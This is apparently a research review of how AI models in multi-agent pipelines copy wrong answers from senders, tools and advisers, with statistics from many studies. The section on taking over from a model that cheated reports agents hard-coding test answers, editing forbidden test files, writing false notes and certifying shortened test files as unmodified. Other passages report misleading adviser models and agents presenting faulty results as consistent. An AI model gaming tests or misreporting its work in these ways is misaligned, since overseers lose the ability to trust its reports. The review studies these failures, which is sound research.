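Receivers often wrote no reasoning, or reasoning that didn't stop them from copying the error. Although the prompt asked for reasoning, GPT-5.4 wrote no real reasoning in 87% of the cases where it followed a natural error, and GPT-4o-mini wrote none in 76%. DeepSeek and Kimi nearly always cited relevant evidence but gave the sender's answer anyway. One question asked which film director is from the US, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter. According to the passages, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut.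 DeepSeek remarked that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then chose Wang as well, "for consistency". In another case, the evidence listed Birmingham City's wins over Aston Villa in 2005 and 2010. Asked for the latest win, DeepSeek quoted only the 2005 match, which was the sender's answer.

Such traces are only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer. Two annotators agreed on 59 of 60 traces that the model had engaged with the evidence, but they could not reliably distinguish traces where it noticed a conflict from those where it explained the conflict away.

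Some of the errors are also debatable. One question asks for the larger area whose most populated island contains a certain church. The island is Tenerife, and the benchmark's answer is Macaronesia, a group of Atlantic archipelagos. Kimi followed the sender and answered the Canary Islands, where Tenerife is also the most populated island. The override rate includes such cases, although deferring to the sender on an ambiguous question is a different kind of failure from copying a wrong birthplace.

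Reasoning helped more in experiments by Soffer and colleagues, where it cut the rate at which 12 open models followed a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. But the peers in those trials gave only answers, while a sender's message in a pipeline usually includes an argument, which the receiver can adopt along with the conclusion.

### Better senders and useful mistakes

A better sender gives the receiver fewer wrong answers to copy. GPT-4o-mini answered 50% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 84.5%. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4 as the sender cuts the wrong messages from 100 in 200 to 31. This lowers the sender's error rate e in the earlier formula, but the copy rate c need not fall, because the receiver has no new reason to reject the wrong messages that remain.

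Gong and colleagues argue that the effect persists with all four senders they tried, whose accuracy ranged from 37% to 85%. Part of their evidence is that messages always helped receivers without evidence more than receivers with it, by 20 to 43 points. This is weak evidence of copying, because even an ideal receiver would need messages less when it had evidence. Kimi's results as a sender on LBMusique are more direct. Kimi got 87 questions wrong. On the 18 of these that the receiver could solve alone, Kimi's message lowered the receiver's score by 23 points. Eighteen questions is a small sample, but the drop suggests that a stronger sender's mistakes can still displace correct answers.

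On the other 69 questions, the same wrong messages raised the receiver's score by 19 points. Kimi wrote long explanations, and in most cases where they helped, the correct answer appeared in the reasoning even though Kimi had concluded something else. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) similarly reports that, with a Gemma model, some messages with wrong answers repeatedly helped the receiver. For example, a wrong solution may contain a useful equation followed by an arithmetic slip.

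This makes it hard to solve the problem by removing messages. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where most drafts were right, removing every message lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 22 points. Removing drafts helps only if the system can identify the wrong ones fairly precisely.

### When models debate

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran such debates among groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. In mixed groups, debate lowered accuracy in 15 of 21 comparisons, though some of the drops were tiny.

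The clearest case of stronger models yielding to a weaker one is the group of two Llamas and one Mistral. After debate, its accuracy fell from 58% to 50% on common-sense questions, from 52% to 44% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 83% to 76% on school mathematics. The Llamas had a majority, so the vote could rarely go from right to wrong unless at least one of them changed its answer. But three Llamas debating each other also lost about 4 points on each test, so the weaker peer accounts for perhaps half of the drop. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated with one Mistral, accuracy fell by about 2 points at most, which is within the margin of error.

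Across the debates, models changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not reduce the changes from right to wrong.

The number of agents that disagree with a model seems to matter a good deal. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all six peers gave the same wrong one, compared with 15.6% when the peers were split. Six correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%. The two effects aren't quite comparable, because the questions that a model misses at first are harder. The share of correct answers abandoned also varied widely among the four models, from 18.4% for Gemma-2-9B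 to 95.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that mixed-model teams did worse than the best single-model team in 6 of 8 comparisons. In one case, however, a Llama and a Ministral model together scored 62% on hard arithmetic, while teams of either model alone scored 39% and 21%. All of these debates used small, older models, and a receiver in a delegated pipeline usually faces one sender and has evidence that debaters lack. The debates support the general point that a model may abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong one, but their rates shouldn't be applied to pipelines.

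### Copying the last number

Very small models sometimes copy a number instead of doing a calculation they could have done. Ming Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied this in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each model wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. Liu then edited the correct solutions, gave them back to the model and had it write only the final answer.

When Liu left the intermediate steps correct but replaced the answer with a wrong number, a Qwen model copied that number 92% of the time and was right 8% of the time. When Liu cut the solution off before the answer, the same model was right 40% of the time. So in roughly a third of the problems, it could finish the calculation but didn't when there was a number to copy. Cutting off the answer raised accuracy less in the Llama and Gemma models, by 10 and 5 points.

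The wording around the number also mattered. When a wrong number followed the complete, correct solution, Qwen copied it 89% of the time if it was presented as the answer, but only 21% of the time if it was presented as a note. A sender's draft takes the form that Qwen copied more often. In the HotpotQA prompts that Gong and colleagues used, the teammate's answer comes after the evidence and is clearly marked as an answer. In the invoice example, the draft would be a line at the end of the prompt giving the total as 3,875.

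The same shortcut probably doesn't explain the behaviour of much larger receivers. Copying of a wrong final number fell to between 5% and 32% in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Liu tested. The models were also completing their own solutions, not reading another model's. The effect depends on having a number to copy, and most of the answers in the HotpotQA experiments were names or short phrases. A useful test would be to place the evidence after the draft and see whether the receivers lose fewer items.

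Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen beforehand. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with low confidence were susceptible to anchoring even when their own estimates were accurate. If receivers behave this way, they should fail mainly on items they would solve alone but with low confidence. Gong and colleagues ran each item three times without the message, but they used settings that make a model give nearly the same output every time, so the repeats reveal little about its confidence.

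## Noticing an error and correcting it

DeepSeek remarked that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang" and then chose Wang too, so it seems to have noticed the error and copied it anyway. The copy rate counts this the same as copying an error without noticing it. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to separately measure whether the receiver notices the error and what it does next.

### Four outcomes for one wrong total

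When the receiver can see the three invoice amounts, it may correct the wrong total of 3,875, notice the mismatch but keep the figure, replace it with another wrong total, or miss the error. The bill comes to 4,185.00 whether the receiver notices the mismatch and keeps the figure or misses the error.

Now suppose the receiver gets 100 wrong totals. It notices 80, keeps half of those anyway and recomputes the other 40, getting 36 right. It has then copied 60 errors, corrected 36 and replaced 4 with new ones, the same figures as in the earlier example with a copy rate of 0.6. If n is the share of errors it notices and k is the share of noticed errors it keeps, the copy rate is

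c = 1 − n(1 − k)

A receiver that noticed all 100 errors but still kept half of them would correct 45. One that still noticed only 80 but tried to correct all 80 would correct 72.

Noticing an error can take much less work than correcting it. If the sender had reported 8,375, a rough estimate would show that amounts of about 1,200, 400 and 2,200 can't add up to that, but it wouldn't give the exact total. The 3,875 is harder to catch because it's close to the estimate and ends in the right digit. The receiver has to add the amounts exactly to notice the error, and by then it has the correct total. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) draws a parallel with memory, where someone who can't recall a fact may still recognise a wrong answer.

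A model may also correct errors it wouldn't report. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its errors and Claude only 10%. Yet both corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of DeepSeek, a stronger model. The comparison is rough because each model worked on its own errors, and a stronger model's remaining errors are probably harder to fix.

### Changing an answer and improving it

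Nilayam and colleagues describe a receiver with two parameters. The detection rate, d, is the share of all answers that it changes. The conditional miscorrection rate, m, is the share of those changes that result in a wrong answer. If a share A of the answers were right at the start and the receiver changes only wrong ones, the accuracy afterwards is

A′ = A + d(1 − m)

because a successful change adds a right answer and an unsuccessful one just swaps one wrong answer for another. By this formula, a review could never lower accuracy.

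Nilayam and colleagues treat changes to right answers as negligible, at under 2% of all changes, but their own results don't fit that. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed 21.7% of them, and 34% of the changes produced a right answer. Accuracy should have risen from 66.5% to 73.9%. It fell to 64.5%. The formula needs another term, h, for the share of all answers that go from right to wrong:

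A′ = A + d(1 − m) − h

Here h is about 9.4 points, or 43% of the changes. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read may explain part of this, but they made up less than 6% of the total. In the earlier formula for the final error, h corresponds to (1 − e)b.

Most of the data come from debates in which three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over five rounds. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-hard contains harder ones, and AIME contains competition problems.

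| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | Answers changed (d) | Changes ending in a wrong answer (m) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 42.0% | 11.9% | 94% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MATH-hard | 67.4% | 13.4% | 80% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | 75.9% | 9.2% | 79% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond | 66.4% | 8.4% | 67% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 36.7% | 21.0% | 84% | 45.2% |
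| gpt-oss-120b, MATH-hard | 80.2% | 3.1% | 73% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH-hard | 79.4% | 1.3% | 64% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA Diamond | 68.6% | 1.7% | 53% | 74.1% |

On MATH-hard, GPT-4.1 and Gemini started with similar accuracy, but GPT-4.1 changed its answers seven times as often. So a model's accuracy on a task doesn't determine how often it changes its answers. In every row of the table, most changes ended in a wrong answer.

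Extra rounds of review can help even when m is above one half, though Nilayam and colleagues infer otherwise. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged, so review helps if it corrects more answers than it spoils. On AIME, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes ended in a wrong answer and accuracy still rose by 8.5 points, which Nilayam and colleagues attribute to majority voting among the three copies.

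It's also doubtful that d measures noticing, because it leaves out errors that a model notices but keeps, and it includes cosmetic changes such as rewriting 12π as 37.7. And m is bound to be high on these benchmarks, because most of the answers still open to correction are to problems the model finds hard. GPT-4o-mini did much better when it had the evidence. Gong and colleagues report that on HotpotQA it departed from 39 of 100 wrong messages and gave the right answer all 39 times.

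None of these debates or self-reviews involved a weaker sender, so the values of d and m don't carry over to delegated pipelines, though the distinction between them still applies as long as h stays in the formula.

### Repair and harm by role

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measures how often a pipeline changes a wrong answer to the right one (a repair) and how often it does the reverse (a harm). A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answers after seeing that proposal, and a critic sees both answers and gives the final one. Barrak tested eight assignments of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to these roles.

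The highest repair rate Barrak reports is 10%, for Claude as executor. This is a share of all the questions Claude handled, not of the wrong answers it received. All the reported rates match whole numbers of questions from AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, and the resulting counts add up exactly to the pipelines' final errors:

| Role | Model | Questions | Repairs | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
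| Executor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 10 | 2 |
| Executor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 789 | 79 | 2 |
| Executor | GPT-4o | 526 | 12 | 7 |
| Critic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 21 | 2 |
| Critic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 526 | 16 | 10 |
| Critic | GPT-4o | 789 | 41 | 7 |

Across the eight pipelines, the planners got 377 of 2,104 questions wrong. The executors repaired 101 of those errors (27%) and made 11 of the 1,727 right answers wrong (0.6%). That left 287 errors. The critics repaired 78 of them (also 27%) and made 19 right answers wrong (1%), leaving 228 errors at the end. Each review therefore reduced the number of errors, but the reviewers left nearly three quarters of the errors they received uncorrected, either copying the wrong answer or replacing it with another.

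Barrak concludes that Gemini is a weak corrector and Claude an excellent executor. Part of the difference comes from the planners they followed, because one of the three pipelines with Claude as executor had GPT-4o, by far the least accurate planner, whereas Gemini followed only Claude or itself. If each planner's errors were spread evenly over its pipelines, Claude repaired about half of the wrong answers it received, Gemini about 14% and GPT-4o about 8%. Gemini's figure is still low, but in two of its three executor pipelines it was reading its own answers, and a model may well repeat a mistake it has just made.

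### The broken calculator

An earlier experiment separated noticing an error from answering correctly more clearly. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models 300 short equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator's output. In one test, the models had to solve the equation, and the output was always wrong. The calculator had changed a digit, shifted the size of the number or flipped its sign. In another, the models only had to accept or reject the output, which was correct half the time.

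The accept-or-reject score also sets a minimum for the share of wrong outputs a model rejected. GPT-3.5 scored 79%, so it must have rejected at least 58% of the wrong outputs, even if it accepted every correct one.

| Model | Right answer despite the wrong output | Accept-or-reject score | Wrong outputs rejected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 79% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 92% | 84% |
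| Command-R | 16% | 62% | 24% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84% | 92% | 84% |

GPT-3.5 could flag at least 58% of the wrong outputs but gave the right answer to only 23% of the equations. The gap between the two rates was at least 8 or 9 points for the other models, except Gemini, which may have had none.

Weak arithmetic explains some of this, but not most of it for GPT-3.5. When Sun and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 answered 46% of the equations correctly. A warning that the tool can be wrong and a request to verify its output raised that to 81%. The model could do the arithmetic but mostly hadn't used its own results. In the accept-or-reject test, however, warnings led the smaller models to reject many correct outputs.

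These models are long out of date, but agents still have trouble noticing unflagged errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents detected faulty tool results 32 percentage points less often when no error message came with them, and missed 41% of such faults. In some of the missed cases, the agent's report to the user presented the inconsistent results as consistent.

### Following advice rated as harmful

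Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six recent models an adviser. The models had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. The adviser, GPT-5, knew the right choice and tried either to help or to mislead. The models succeeded on about 71% of tasks alone, 91% with helpful advice, and about 31% with misleading advice.

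In a modified version, Robinson and colleagues also asked each agent to rate the advised action from −1 (entirely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Harmful suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones +0.54. The researchers conclude that the agents can judge advice well enough but trust it too readily.

That's plausible, though averages can hide many misjudgements. An agent that gave 74% of harmful suggestions the lowest rating and 26% the highest would also average about −0.47. Still, bad advice made the models fail more than half of the tasks they would otherwise have solved, which is hard to explain by misjudgement alone. It's also possible that agents judge advice only when asked. If so, they didn't notice the bad advice in the main experiment, even though they were able to.

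Two remedies helped. A sentence in the prompt saying that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points on average. A more elaborate program, which recovered 36, asks the model three separate questions: what action the adviser recommends, how good that action is (without showing the adviser's argument), and what the model would do with no advice. It then compares τ, the model's estimated success rate alone, with λ, its trust in the adviser, and follows whichever is higher if the two actions differ. In tasks with a single decision, λ starts at 0.5 and a rating of v changes it to

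λ = 0.5 + 0.25v|v|

With τ at 0.7, the advice is chosen only if v is above about 0.89, far higher than the average rating of good advice. So the program probably works mainly by making the model decide for itself. That would also explain why it lost 17 of the 20 points that good advice had added.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found the same trade-off with errors that models register internally but don't mention. Simple classifiers could detect these errors from a model's internal activity, but prompting the model again whenever a classifier flagged an error made correct answers wrong about as often as it fixed wrong ones.

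The adviser in Robinson and colleagues' experiments was trying to deceive and could tailor its arguments to the right answer. A weaker model that makes an honest mistake does neither, so a delegated pipeline would probably lose less than the 40 points lost in those experiments.

### Taking over from a model that cheated

A receiver can also inherit a fault that the sender introduced on purpose. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) replayed sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on a coding test, written a false record or vouched for someone else's misconduct. Partway through, a different model took over with all the earlier messages and files. To pass, it had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims. Wu and colleagues counted only tasks that the model could solve alone.

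Five frontier models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they began the same tasks themselves. Individual scores ranged from 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for Gemini 4 Argon. The 16-point difference reflects more than the effect of inheriting bad work, because a takeover also requires the model to admit what happened. But the models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code, often after the model had pointed it out.

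In one task, a faulty test expected the answer 9 where the right answer was 0. Kimi K3 had added a line that returned 9 only for the test's input, so that the test passed. When Opus took over, it called the 9 a typo in the test, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and reported the failing test. In a similar task, the earlier model had edited the test file, which the rules forbade. This time Opus restored the file, but Astra left the edit in.

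A small follow-up helps to separate noticing an error from correcting it. Wu and colleagues showed the new model a list of the changes made before it took over. Edited test files then survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, so the models had mostly failed to notice that anyone had edited the tests. The list made much less difference to code written to satisfy a faulty test, which was in a file the model was already working on. That code survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22.

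Across the 19 models that Wu and colleagues tested, most failed takeovers came after the model had recognised the problem. The true share is probably higher, because only problems that the model mentioned were counted. The measure is also noisy, because the two main AI judges gave the same label to only 67% of the messages in takeover tasks.

Over the whole benchmark, which covers seven other kinds of teamwork, models with higher overall scores tended to have noticed the problem in a larger share of their failures (r = 0.78). The failures left in strong models are therefore less often failures to notice. This share can rise even when the number of ignored problems falls. For example, if a weak model fails 50 of 100 tests, 15 of them after noticing the problem, and a strong one fails 20, 12 of them after noticing, the share doubles from 30% to 60% while the number falls from 15 to 12.

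Correcting inherited misconduct has consequences that correcting an arithmetic slip does not. Nobody benefits from the wrong total of 3,875, and once the receiver has added the amounts, it can replace the figure without causing problems. Suppose instead that the sender had changed the total to match a purchase order, because the accounting system rejects invoices that don't match. If the receiver corrected the total, the system would reject the invoice, and the receiver would have to explain why. Similarly, deleting Kimi's line made a test fail shortly before a deadline, while a colleague was asking for that line. A model that readily corrects a sum may still keep a cheat under that kind of pressure.

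Misconduct also needs more than one repair, whereas a wrong total needs correcting in only one place. In a simulated clinical trial, an earlier model had stated in a signed note that it had found no discrepancies in the patient records. DeepSeek V4 Pro took over, found two unrecorded falls, one with a broken wrist, and told the lead researcher about both. But it left the false note unchanged in the file, and the researcher was due to read the note before signing off the data.

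A model that cheats may also hide the evidence. In a pilot task that didn't count towards the scores, DeepSeek cut a test file from 15 checks to 4 and then said it had left the tests alone. Astra, Opus and Claude Fable 5.1 each took over this session without access to the original file, and all three certified the shortened file as unmodified. The only remaining clue that the file had once contained more checks was an accurate early message about a failing check, which all three dismissed as mistaken.

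## Whether copying of wrong values falls as models improve

An honest mistake such as the invoice total of 3,875 is a simpler thing to inherit than a cheat, and people usually hope that better models will catch more such mistakes. That hope combines two claims:

1. Stronger receivers make fewer final errors.
2. Stronger receivers copy a smaller share of wrong values.

The first can hold without the second. Suppose a weaker and a stronger receiver each get the same 1,000 invoice totals, 100 of them wrong:

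| | Weaker receiver | Stronger receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong totals copied | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong totals rejected, then recomputed wrongly | 16 of 40 | 3 of 30 |
| Correct totals spoiled | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Wrong invoices at the end | 121 | 82 |

The stronger receiver copies more of the sender's errors but still sends out a third fewer wrong invoices, because it recomputes more accurately and changes fewer correct totals to wrong ones. Anyone who compared only the final invoices would wrongly conclude that it catches more of the sender's errors. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) makes a similar point about any extra model call, that overall accuracy shows only the net effect of fixes and new errors. The rates of both also varied between settings in its experiments, so a model's copy rate on one task with one prompt may not carry over to another.

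### Wrong answers from a calculator

No published study seems to plot copy rate against capability for calculations that one model delegates to another. The closest is *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), which gave nine open-weight models arithmetic problems with a proposed answer, presented as either a tool's output or a user's remark. For example, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 when the correct answer is 127.

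Kawada and Kellis first sampled each model's unaided answers to find its most common mistake on each problem. They then measured how often the model adopted that mistake when someone else proposed it, and how often it adopted a comparable wrong value that it had never produced itself.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Copied a wrong value it had never produced | Copied its own typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
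| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 92% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | close to the maximum | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | close to the maximum | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 66% | 97.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4 | 55% | 93.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 6% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 47% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 66% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 63% | 99.3% |

The third column measures copying better than the last column does. On at least 77% of the problems in this comparison, the model already rated its typical mistake as more likely than the correct answer, so the last column includes many errors it would have made anyway.

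Larger Gemma and Qwen models copy unfamiliar values less often than smaller ones, but larger Llama models copy them more often. Across the seven models with exact figures for unfamiliar values, the rank correlation between size and copying is about 0.05, with a rough 95% interval from −0.7 to 0.8. For typical mistakes, the correlation across all nine models is 0.46, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.9. Both intervals include no trend as well as a strong one. With seven models, only a correlation beyond about ±0.79 would be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate trend would probably go undetected.

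Whether copying falls also depends on the kind of problem. Kawada and Kellis found that stronger models adopted proposed answers less often on arithmetic word problems, but not on logic puzzles, where a set of true-or-false values has to satisfy every condition. On the puzzles, the models had to judge some proposed solutions in one set of trials and use them in another. All twelve models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions they had rejected as invalid, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas adopted all of them.

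Wrong values also do far more harm to stronger solvers, which have more right answers to lose. On problems that the models almost never solved unaided, a wrong value close to the truth raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because it gave them a rough idea of the answer. On problems they always solved unaided, the same kind of value cut accuracy from 100% to 41%. The stronger solvers still ended up with more right answers, consistent with the first claim.

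### Outdated notes and the missing correction

The clearest evidence for the second claim is in *The Delegation Danger Band*, which tested small Qwen3 models on closed-choice questions. In one kind of task, a model had to add up transactions and decide which category had the highest total. The model was always given the transactions, so every question was in case B. In the main test, the model also received a correct note and up to 32 copies of an outdated note with a wrong answer.

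| Model | Accuracy from the evidence alone | Followed the outdated note (8 copies) | Followed it (32 copies) | Change in accuracy with all notes (32 copies) | Followed it when there was no correct note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53% | 44% | 45% | 0 points | 69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 38% | 51% | −19 points | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 2% | 3% | +15 points | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 1% | 2% | +13 points | 94% |
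| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 0% | 0% | +20 points | – |

With eight outdated copies, each extra 10 points of unaided accuracy was associated with about 15 points less reliance on the outdated note (slope −1.46, 95% interval −1.72 to −1.26). The slopes were shallower but still clearly negative on two sets of reading questions, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. Rank correlations across the four task families ranged from −0.80 to −0.91.

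Those intervals are narrow because the analysis resampled test questions, and there were thousands of them. It did not resample the models, and the trend rests on only four. Four models in random order would line up perfectly in the expected direction 1 time in 24. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence of a difference between these particular models than of a general relationship between capability and copying.

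The 1.7-billion-parameter model lost the most, scoring 19 points lower than when it worked from the evidence alone. The smallest model also followed the outdated note often, but it gained about as much from the correct note as it lost from the outdated one. This is the "danger band" of the title: a model good enough to have accuracy to lose but still likely to follow the outdated note. The same pattern appeared when a model wrote its own conclusion, revised it after seeing more transactions and passed everything to a copy of itself. The 1.7-billion-parameter copy then lost 43 points, while the 8-billion-parameter copy had no measurable loss.

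The trend disappears in the table's last column, which shows results without the correct note. All four models followed the outdated note in most cases, and the weakest model followed it least. In the main test, the larger models had handled the outdated note by comparing it with the conflicting correct one. When they had only the outdated note, they mostly accepted it instead of adding up the transactions.

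A delegated pipeline usually resembles this last condition. The receiver of the invoice gets a single total, 3,875, and no second total to compare it with. The match isn't exact, because a pipeline would normally pass on the wrong value once, while the experiment could repeat it many times. Still, the strong negative correlations come from a condition that a receiver is seldom in. In the more realistic condition, a model that could answer 85% of the questions alone had a copy rate of 94%.

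Removing the outdated notes and passing on only the correct one raised accuracy by 21 points on the synthetic tasks, 10 on MuSiQue and 7 on HotpotQA, averaged over the four models. Nearly all of the synthetic gain came from the two smallest models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 50 points and the smallest gained 30, while the other two gained only 2 or 3. These gains are upper limits, since the experimenters knew which note was correct. A simpler rule, which gave a fresh start to any model whose unaided accuracy was below a fixed level, raised accuracy by 5 points on the synthetic tasks but lowered it by 5 on MuSiQue.

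### Haiku, Sonnet and a tool that lies once

There is less evidence about commercial models. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems. Both models had instructions to compute with tools instead of by hand. In some trials, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one.

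Haiku and Sonnet both answered every graded problem correctly when the tools worked. When a tool returned a corrupted result, Haiku's accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points (21 of 29 correct) and Sonnet's by 18.5 (22 of 27 correct). Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi conclude that the weaker model "degrades substantially more".

The samples are too small to show that Sonnet is less vulnerable than Haiku. The gap between the two models' falls is 9 points, with a simple 95% interval of about −13 to +31, so Sonnet could easily be the more vulnerable model. The experiment would need roughly 330 corrupted trials per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. When the models could ask a fresh copy of themselves to review a result, the gap nearly disappeared: Haiku got 23 of 29 right and Sonnet 20 of 25.

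The instructions made a bigger difference than the choice of model. When the program required each model to reconsider its work before submitting a final answer, Haiku got 28 of 28 right and Sonnet 27 of 27. In the two setups where checking was optional, the models succeeded in 76 of the 78 trials in which they checked and 12 of the 31 in which they didn't. Models may be more likely to check when an error is easy to spot, so checking may not account for all of that difference, but these models very probably could correct a wrong sum.

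However, the test's design partly explains the perfect score under required checking. The program corrupted only one call, so a model that repeated the call got the right value, which happened in 11 of 55 trials. The problems were also easy enough to solve without the call, as Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi acknowledge.

The opposite failure, rejecting a correct value, is also common. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined open models trained to write and run code while solving mathematics problems. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and its tool's result, and in over half of those conflicts the model kept to its own reasoning. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The tool returned the correct value, 17, but the model answered 18.

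At least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct tool result, for each of four models on each of four sets of problems. These percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often a model rejects a tool's result overall. The audit also relied on a language model to spot the conflicts.

Xu and colleagues' models reasoned at length before running any code, while Haiku and Sonnet had instructions to leave the arithmetic to the tool. That may be why the former relied too much on their own reasoning and the latter relied too much on the tool. A falling copy rate is therefore not necessarily an improvement, since a model that relies more on its own reasoning may also reject more correct values.

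Xu and colleagues got better results by using the model's confidence in the code it had just written. They told the model to accept the result if confidence was high and to rethink otherwise. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, with the largest gain in a 32-billion-parameter model, so the larger models still had the problem.

### How scoring creates or hides a trend

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran the same tasks with and without one planted error. For example, after a model requested the weather in London, a program changed the request to Manchester and returned Manchester's weather. The model could notice the wrong city and ask again.

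Gurram scored 1,085 pairs of runs in two ways. The first used a validator, a fixed program that recomputed the right result and checked every call and reported value against it. By this measure, the planted error raised the error rate by 22.0 points (interval 18.4 to 25.5). When a panel of three language models judged the runs instead, the rise was 2.5 points, which was not significant.

The judges did badly because they had to compare each answer with a stored reference that only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". A judge can't use that to tell whether a temperature is right. The panel marked 67% of answers wrong even without the planted error, so adding the error changed few of its verdicts. For one model, DeepSeek-V3, the planted error reduced mistakes by 6 points according to the panel but increased them by 33 according to the validator. Ranking models by such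 judgements could produce almost any trend.

Even with a sound validator, the trend depends on the denominator and on which models count. These are the validator's results by model:

| Model | Right without the planted error | Of those, lost with it |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 27 of 35 (77%) | 12 (44%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 123 of 175 (70%) | 71 (58%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 116 of 175 (66%) | 56 (48%) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 101 of 175 (58%) | 65 (64%) |
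| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82 of 175 (47%) | 67 (82%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 of 175 (33%) | 13 (22%) |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 of 175 (5%) | 2 (22%) |

The planted error made GPT-3.5 lose a far larger share of its right answers than o3-mini did. Their error rates rose by similar amounts, 36 points for GPT-3.5 and 34 for o3-mini, but GPT-3.5 had fewer right answers to begin with.

The bottom two models look the most robust because they often failed to use the tools, and so had no wrong result to copy. Gemini ran no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with a planted error, and GPT-4o-mini ran none in 95. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between unaided accuracy and the share of answers lost is about +0.3, which suggests that better models are slightly more vulnerable. Without the bottom two, the correlation is −0.9, which suggests that better models are much less vulnerable.

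The second figure is the more sensible one, and it's some evidence that stronger receivers copy less. But it's a correlation across five old models, chosen after seeing the results, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about once in 12 tries. Also, not all of the 286 lost answers were copies, since 39 ended with the model declining the task and 48 with the job unfinished.

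A similar problem affects evidence for the opposite trend. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) had Qwen2.5 models sort research papers by subject with help from a small specialised predictor. The models agreed with the predictor 60% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. Wang and Vemuri conclude that capability brings "more complete deference".

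Agreement with right predictions counts here as much as agreement with wrong ones. The smallest of those three models scored 12 to 28 points below the predictor, so many of its disagreements with the predictor were probably errors. Without the tool, the largest model was right on only 16% to 42% of papers, depending on how closely a paper's subject matched those of its neighbours in the citation network. The predictor was right on 30% to 71%, so deferring to it was mostly the right policy. How the largest model used the tool is more telling than how often it agreed. In 83% of cases it made one call, took the predicted label and never looked at a second output designed to warn that the label might be wrong.

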